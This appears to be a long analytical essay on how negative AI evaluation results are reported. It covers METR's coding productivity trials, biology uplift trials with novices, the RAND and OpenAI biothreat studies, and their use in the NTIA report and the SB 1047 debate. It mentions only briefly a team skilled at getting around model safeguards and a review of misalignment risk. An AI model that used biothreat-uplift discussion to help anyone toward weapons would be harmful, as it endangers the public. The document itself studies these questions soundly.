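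*Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) has the careful subtitle "AI Coding Tools Can Actually Reduce Productivity". When the journalist Timothy B. Lee recommended the article to his readers, he wrote that AI had reduced experienced programmers' productivity by 19 percent. The 19% was the increase in the time tasks took. A programmer whose tasks take 19% longer finishes 1/1.19, or 84%, as many in the same time, so productivity fell by 16%. The error is small, but the same confusion of time with productivity did more damage to METR's next result.

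Some writers still reported the slowdown as current a year later. In July 2026 the Chinese portal Sina carried *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), whose title means "AI-written code lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The article gave the number of programmers and tasks and described the old, complex projects, but the date of the trial appeared only in the web address at the bottom. It attributed the limitations to "current" AI tools, although METR had by then published newer estimates that suggested a speedup.

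### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. It published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Group | Programmers | Change in task time | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
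| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both new estimates are negative, meaning tasks took less time with AI, but both intervals include zero. METR also had a more serious reason for calling the data "an unreliable signal". More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

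Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer keeps every task that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the experiment will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the gain. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away more people. Some programmers could not say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

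### An 18% gain or an 18% loss

People retold the follow-up in contradictory ways. In April 2026, the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warned readers about posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts left out the confidence interval, the group's size of ten people, and METR's statement that the data were unreliable. They were probably right that productivity rose, since the programmers and tasks missing from the study were the ones for which people expected AI to help most.

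The correction was also slightly overstated. According to the blog post, METR could not complete the experiment because programmers "won't work without" AI, but METR collected data on more than 800 tasks and thought the problem affected a minority of programmers and tasks. The post gives neither of the new estimates, so its readers learn that the 18% is wrong but not what METR reported.

Another blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), drew the opposite conclusion, that programmers were "still 19% slower" with AI. It also said METR had compared them with matched programmers who had no AI, but METR had compared tasks, not groups of people.

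*Vibe Coding*, a longer academic review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), contains a subtler mistake. They wrote that the follow-up left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged". Their table lists the 2025 result as −19% and the follow-up as −18%, and their chart shows the two side by side among the negative findings about AI. They reasonably changed METR's +19% to −19% to express a loss of productivity, but they copied the −18% without changing its sign. On their scale, it should have been positive. METR's announcement made this easy to get wrong because it called the result "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown.

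The mistake matters for the review's main conjecture, that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows work, on old, established code. With the sign corrected, the estimated gain is larger for the programmers from the first trial, who had worked on large, mature projects, than for the new recruits, whose projects included smaller and newer ones. This is the reverse of what the conjecture predicts, but it is only weak evidence against it because the intervals are wide and many tasks are missing.

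Some readers of the original result never saw the update, or saw it late. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) says the slowdown had been "all over the place", but that its writer found METR's February announcement only some time after it came out.

Among other methods, METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long an engineer without AI would have taken to do tasks from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts. The estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR employees on the work they did with the tool. The researcher treated those figures as a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

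METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. The comparison group also had AI, so the 1.8-times speed-up is the advantage of the newer model over the older one, and it would be wrong to report it as the benefit of using AI at all.

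### Active Site's laboratory trial

METR's programmers were experts in their own projects. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a trial with beginners, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial's 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' biological safety filters were off.

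For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They had the equipment and materials but no instructions. Scientists judged whether each sample met the criteria without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

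| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### Four people against five

The percentages in the last row represent four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group. With two more successes, the AI group would have come out ahead. The reported P value of 0.759 means that, if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that AI helped, though it doesn't show that AI had no benefit either.

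The trial left a wide range of effects possible. Participants with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, about five of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded without it, and the interval allows for anywhere from about one to about 13 successes with it. An increase from five successful beginners to 13 would matter a great deal to anyone worried about misuse.

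Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small. They had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A reader who initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect would still give the doubling about a 40% chance after learning only that the result was not significant. The actual counts, four successes in the AI group and five in the internet group, lower that to roughly 30%.

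The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because they had learned so little from the planned one. Its result therefore deserves less weight than one from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

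The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, all but the last step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every step. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this with AI and 63% without it.

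### How the beginners used the models

Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their cells or an unfamiliar machine and asked for advice. All participants had received four hours of training in using AI models. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model.

People who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the trial gives little support to the idea that better users would have done better. The models also made mistakes. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA and reagents, the models often recommended the wrong ones, and a beginner has little chance of noticing. The null result therefore reflects both the models and the people using them, and the trial cannot separate how much each contributed. Hong and colleagues caution against using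 the result as an estimate of the worst case, since users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models.

Novices did far better with AI in a study done at a computer rather than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also published in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared the same two conditions, internet with and without AI models, on eight sets of biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

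The two findings are compatible because a model can supply a written answer almost in full but cannot keep a dish of cells free of contamination. The 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies also used written tasks. A headline that AI makes novices four times better at biology would need the qualifier "at a computer", and one that AI does not help them would need "in a laboratory, in mid-2025". In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Many participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers, so the fourfold gain understates what the models had to offer.

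### Headlines about the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues put the date and the kind of participant in their title. In the abstract, they conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" the share of novices who finished complex laboratory work, though they also mention a modest benefit. They report the percentages and the P value for the main outcome there, but not the number of people who succeeded, the interval from 0.24 to 2.62, or that the trial was too small. Someone who reads only the abstract can see that the difference was not significant, but not that it amounts to one person.

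Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is more open about this. It tells general readers that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", and that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The technology site Quantum Zeitgeist covered the same abstract under the headline *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The figure comes from the core task on which the AI group did best. It is correct, but 55% of the people without AI also succeeded, so most of that success cannot be due to the models. The article itself reports no significant improvement overall. The headline made a null result look like a success by leaving out the comparison group, whereas most headlines about METR's trial made a failure in one setting look general by leaving out the setting.

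### What forecasters had expected

The laboratory result surprised people who had studied the question, which is the strongest reason to take it seriously. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

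| Median forecast of success at all core tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The typical forecast was that 27% of beginners would succeed with AI, which would have been about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group, but only four succeeded. Even allowing for chance, that result is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%, so the trial refuted the forecast.

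The trial did much less to refute the forecasts of how much AI would help. The overall median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. In their summary, Parry and colleagues describe forecasts of "how much LLMs would improve performance", but the figures they then give, a forecast 27% against an actual 5%, are success rates of people with AI, not improvements.

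Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a sensible revision for a small trial of last year's models. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

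In a post for METR, one of the trial's organizers argues that such results deserve weight. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this would let a beginner do the work. Experts also disagreed about how many beginners would succeed without any AI. The trial provided a baseline for that, which would make a future gain of, say, 15 percentage points much easier to interpret.

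The same organizer warns against using a trial as the only basis for judging risk. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model, and this trial covered only beginners, not experts who want help with something new. Trials are also slow. AI companies released four new frontier models during this trial, and by the time Active Site published the results, the tested models were no longer the best available.

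## How negative findings are used in policy documents and debates

Officials and politicians were arguing about AI and biological weapons long before Active Site ran its laboratory trial. From January 2024 they could draw on two uplift trials, one by RAND, a US research institute, and one by OpenAI. Both used written tasks, and neither reported a statistically significant benefit from AI.

### RAND's planning exercise

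Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an exercise in which teams of three researchers played terrorists or other attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model. RAND used two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

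Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, which penalizes lopsided plans. A plan with 3 for both gets 3.0, while one with 5 and 1 gets √5, or about 2.2.

| Group | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
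| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both AI groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The researchers acknowledged that 12 teams were enough to detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the models may have made the plans clearly worse or moderately better.

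Some of the result reflects safeguards rather than ability. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. RAND did not test models without safeguards or models fine-tuned for the purpose, but it did add a team skilled at getting around safeguards. That team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attribute the score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. Only four experts scored the plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

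The report's conclusions are hard to reconcile. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but also that planning such an attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. The second claim puts an upper bound on what those models could do, and twelve teams using two models, one of which often refused to answer, cannot establish such a bound.

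RAND kept the stronger claim in its publicity, telling policymakers in a 2024 newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The item left out the number of teams and the refusals but mentioned that the technology was still developing. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result, since the teams had only written plans. Mouton was more careful than the newsletter item in a comment quoted by DailyAI, saying that the failure of today's models did not mean later ones would fail too.

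### OpenAI's trial and the disputed correction

OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), six days after RAND's newsletter. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, in a session of up to five hours. The graders did not know who had used the model.

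GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biology experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and that of students' answers by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so nobody can tell whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because their model answered the dangerous questions.

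The gain was statistically significant only without a correction for the number of tests. Researchers who run many tests will find some "significant" results by chance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has to reach 0.5%. After OpenAI applied the correction, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

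Marcus, who would later call Apple's puzzle paper a possible knockout blow to language models, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test and underreported a real danger. In his view, the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, so it needed no correction for multiple comparisons. He also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only one time in 32. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered worrying, compared with one of the 25 without it.

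Marcus's objection to the correction is good, but his other two points are weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so if the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably lead on every task. Four experts succeeded with GPT-4 and one without it, but if five people out of 50 succeed and the model makes no difference, at least four of them will be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

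Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but also makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose a model has a fairly large effect, improving people's scores by 0.7 standard deviations. With 25 people in each group, a single test would detect this almost 80% of the time, but a test corrected for ten comparisons would detect it only a little over 40% of the time. OpenAI intended the study as an early version of a "tripwire" to warn of dangerous models, and acknowledged that for this purpose, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

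News items reported the mild uplift as no uplift. The education company DeepLearning.AI titled its item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and continued the headline with "Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search". Walsh warned readers not to treat either trial as conclusive, but still summarized both as finding that a chatbot gave people no advantage.

### The NTIA report on open model weights

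In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights anyone can download. Meta and other companies were releasing such models, and some experts wanted the government to restrict them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, was responsible for the report.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of the models then available. The agency's reason was that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

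NTIA's *Public Safety*, the report's chapter on weapons, contains a much stronger claim: "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with what is on the internet. The sentence's footnote cites no trial and only mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a "counterpoint". A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had written, citing RAND, that it "remains unclear" how much open models add to closed models and search engines.

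The notes to the chapter cite RAND's study five times but never cite OpenAI's. RAND had tested two models from the previous summer, so its study could not support a statement about every model of July 2024. OpenAI had reported a mild benefit that it could not distinguish from chance, which is different from no benefit.

RAND's result is also particularly weak evidence about open models. One of its models was unhelpful largely because it refused to answer, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards. NTIA noted that researchers had done this to one of Meta's models for less than $200. OpenAI's results with experts, who used a GPT-4 that did not refuse, were better evidence of what an open model of similar ability might do. Those results would have given NTIA some support, since the experts' gain was modest and most open models at the time were weaker than GPT-4.

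The recommendation did not depend on the sentence about "no current models". NTIA acknowledged the weakness of its approach, which is that evidence of a danger might arise only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

That summer the California legislature was debating state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required companies to test whether models that cost more than $100 million to train could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to take reasonable steps against any such danger they found. Opponents said there was too little evidence for such a law. The three letters discussed below do not mention RAND's or OpenAI's trial, but the first cites the NTIA report.

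In an August 7 letter to Wiener, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024), which found that past studies mostly "do not clearly assess the marginal risk", meaning the risk that open models add to that of closed models and older technology. A shortage of good studies means there is little evidence of safety as well as little evidence of harm, but Lofgren did not mention the lack of evidence of safety.

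Lofgren's letter similarly presented the NTIA report as evidence against restrictions, although NTIA had found the evidence insufficient to settle the question. Lofgren allowed that the risks of releasing dangerous models openly might justify the bill's precautions, then wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise" and cited NTIA. She did describe the agency's recommendation accurately, including the words "at this time" and the advice to keep monitoring.

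Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California State Assembly on August 19 that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for the bill. In a footnote, they added that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models, which are abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. They cited a 2023 paper in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If only flawless answers count, as in Apple's puzzle tests, a score can jump even when the ability improves steadily. The paper therefore gave reason to expect gradual progress, but it didn't suggest that the abilities were unreal.

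In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of business and technology groups told Governor Gavin Newsom that, according to the latest academic research, language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, meaning they pose no existential threat". R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates the letter to August 27. The coalition cited an item on ScienceDaily, a site that republishes press releases, rather than the study itself. The claim also has little to do with the bill, which was mainly about harm much smaller than human extinction. A model would not need to learn independently to help someone trying to make a weapon.

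Supporters of the bill also used evidence selectively. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that experts "have shown" that models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability in building biological weapons. His sources were newspaper and magazine articles that quoted worried experts, one of whom had tested a model intensively. Neither his letter nor Lofgren's mentioned the two published controlled trials, which had found no significant effect.

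Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Roll Call (2024) reported that Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress were among those who had urged the veto. Lofgren repeated in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Newsom also asked for a more empirical approach in his veto message, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The claim that AI had failed to help would-be attackers was at most one influence on his decision.

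### Readings of GPT-5

In early 2024, Marcus warned that even if GPT-4 could not help anyone make a weapon, that would not show whether GPT-5 could. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and many people thought it was a smaller advance than the company had led them to expect.

Within days of the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that people who feared AI had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its competitors far behind, but that the best models from several companies had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He did not claim that progress had stopped, and he praised the improvement in quality and price.

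The similar scores are reasonable evidence that no company's model had yet pulled ahead by improving itself. They don't show that this will never happen, and they have no bearing on other dangers, because several companies can have equally dangerous models. Disappointment is an even worse measure of ability, because it depends on what people expected.

OpenAI had meanwhile come to see the biological risk as more serious. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk class in its safety policy. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the version that reasons at length as high-risk for biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but added safeguards as a precaution. People could therefore fairly describe the model as both a letdown and the first of OpenAI's main models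 to need these safeguards.

### The inability argument in company safety documents

Before GPT-5, OpenAI could point to GPT-4's modest results as a reason why the model did not need such strict protection. AI companies often justify a release in this way. Written out in full, the inability argument has four premises:

1. To cause a certain harm, the model or a person using it would need a certain ability from the model.
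2. The model failed tests of that ability.
3. The tests would probably have revealed the ability if the model had it.
4. Nobody will be able to add the ability after release, for instance by training the model further or giving it better tools.

If all four are true, the release is unlikely to lead to that harm. This argument is strong when a model is far from having the ability, because it does not depend on safeguards or on the model behaving as intended. For example, a model limited to school-level biology would not help a terrorist even if somebody stole it and removed every filter.

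The failed test supports only the second premise. RAND's study gives weak support to the third, because few teams took part and one model often refused. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code, and OpenAI acknowledged that these tools might have made it noticeably more useful. The fourth premise is hardest to defend for open models, since anyone can modify them and the developer cannot undo the release.

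Researchers also disagree about the first premise. Many experts think that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn in a laboratory and cannot easily get from text. If so, a model's written advice would not be enough for a beginner. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The Active Site trial is evidence for the tacit knowledge view, since very few of its beginners completed the core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

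RAND published Brent and McKelvey's paper less than two years after its newsletter had told policymakers that models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. The two publications do not necessarily contradict each other, because the models had changed in the meantime. Anyone who still cites the 2024 study to claim that AI does not help with biological weapons is relying on a finding about chatbots from summer 2023.

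Inability arguments also apply to misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

A writer could shorten METR's judgment to "METR agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models is low", and a headline writer could turn that into "Independent review finds Anthropic's models safe". The shorter sentence is accurate but omits the reason, which is that the models are too weak to do enough damage. The headline makes it sound as if METR had found the models well behaved. The reason matters once the company trains a stronger model. Reliable safeguards might keep that model safe too, but an argument based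 on the models' limited abilities weakens with every increase in ability, and the company eventually needs a different one.

The opposite mistake would be to report that METR found Anthropic's models dangerous. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe poses a low risk as long as it cannot, whatever the reason. A reporter could write that the risk is "probably low for the models reviewed, mainly because they are not capable enough", which includes both the conclusion and its limits.

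### Whether rules should wait for evidence

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what a government should do when tests have found no danger, or when nobody has run good tests. Lofgren and others hold that strict rules should wait for evidence of harm or of a dangerous ability.

Their case is strongest where a rule has definite drawbacks. Lofgren argued that SB 1047 would make companies liable under testing standards that did not exist yet, and would discourage them from releasing the open models that small firms and researchers depend on. Lofgren and Eshoo thought that controls on the physical materials and equipment for making weapons would do more good, because they work whether an attacker learns from an AI model or from a library. The RAND study partly supports this. Only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in its database, which covers 50 years, used a biological weapon, and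 the median number of deaths was zero. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions were already easy to find online, which suggests that something other than a lack of information has been stopping attackers.

If a model provides only the information a search engine would, a law that restricts the model but not the search engine may be unfair and achieves little. This is why NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk.

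Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence is often missing because nobody has run the tests. They think that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

The biology trials show why tests can be missing. RAND would have needed about 120 teams to detect a difference as small as the one it observed. Walsh noted that an independent institute does not automatically get access to unreleased or modified models, such as the version of GPT-4 without refusals. He added that a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own model. Waiting for clear evidence can also be harmful if the first such evidence is an attack. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was not acceptable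 to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

Comparisons with existing technology can also hide a growing danger, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model increases a risk by 5%, every release looks harmless compared with the last, but after ten releases the risk is 1.63 times its starting level (1.05^10). The report proposes deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable and comparing each model with that fixed level.

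The SB 1047 debate exposed a weakness in each side's position. Opponents rejected the bill for lack of evidence, although it would have made companies run tests that could have supplied some. A lack of proper testing is a reason to test, but it doesn't prove that a danger exists. If supporters of regulation dismiss every negative result because a better test might have gone differently, no result could change their minds. A large trial of a current model with skilled users and no refusals should reassure people if it finds nothing.

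Some proposals would have governments gather evidence first and keep stricter measures in reserve. Casper and colleagues list 15 such "evidence-seeking" goals. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, by compelling audits and disclosures if necessary. The government would then compare the evidence with thresholds set beforehand and restrict access to models if the results justified it. A negative finding would be a clear but temporary reason not to restrict the models tested so far.

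California moved in this direction after the veto. Lofgren and Eshoo had opposed SB 1047 but welcomed its protection for whistleblowers and its requirement that companies report publicly on their models. In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. In a press release, he quoted a state working group's conclusion that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks involving novices had grown since March of that year. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

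Disclosing a result does not settle how bad it has to be before a government acts. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for concern but admitted that nobody knew what increase in access to information would be dangerous. Without an agreed threshold, a legislator can call a gain of 0.88 points negligible or alarming, and the trial cannot show which is right.

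## What experiments and surveys show about readers

A legislator who reads that a model failed a test has to decide how much to infer from the failure about other tasks. Researchers have studied this kind of judgment by showing people an AI system's mistakes and measuring how their expectations change. Surveys measure what the public believes AI can do, but not where those beliefs came from.

### Predicting ChatGPT's results in mathematics

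In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) had adults attempt 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for school students. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people. Participants in the main experiment expected a different pattern. Of these, 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do.

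| | Problems easiest for people | Problems hardest for people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | About 80% | About 80% |

The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

The researchers also asked 809 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a certain hard problem, showed them whether it had solved a different problem, and then asked them to estimate again. Participants lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed a problem that was easy for people than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

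A problem's difficulty affected people's expectations of the AI less when the AI failed than when it succeeded. About 9% of people missed the easy problems that the AI failed, and 77% missed the hard ones. Over that range, the study's estimates imply that failing an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. After successes, the corresponding difference was about 13 points.

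### How human projection works

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these results by human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. People treat mathematical ability as a single quantity that affects every result. Able students rarely fail easy problems, so people take such a failure as a sign of low ability and expect worse results on all the other problems. This reasoning works for students but misleads people about ChatGPT, because the problems that people found easy were no easier for the model.

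Suppose half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong students fail an easy problem 2% of the time, and weak students 20%. Strong students fail a hard problem 50% of the time, and weak students 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a student is strong falls from 50% to 9% if the student fails the easy problem (0.02 / 0.22), but only to 38% if they fail the hard one (0.50 / 1.30).

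Suppose that a strong AI model fails 10% of problems and a weak one fails 40%, regardless of how hard people find them. If a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, a failure on any problem lowers the chance that it is strong from 50% to 20% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40)). Someone who judges the model as they would judge a student will be too pessimistic after it fails an easy problem and too optimistic after it fails a hard one.

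People may project only in part, which the researchers express as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). If a task has a difficulty of 10 for people and 60 for AI, someone with a λ of 0.8 perceives a difficulty of 20, so a failure looks to them like a mistake on a fairly easy task.

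Most users know little about how a model works or what its developers trained it on, so it is sensible for them to guess at first that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection an error. The less human and AI difficulty match, the more the guess misleads users, and the evidence here of a mismatch comes from one 2023 model and school mathematics. The First Proof test of June 2026 suggests that the mismatch persists in research mathematics, where the problems that had taken people longest were not always the hardest for AI.

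*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for choices. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, and their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Projection can also make people expect too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the harder problems. When the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Those who chose it for both had apparently seen it do well on hard problems and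 concluded that it must be better at easy ones too. Interviewed by Zaino (2025) for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux said that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

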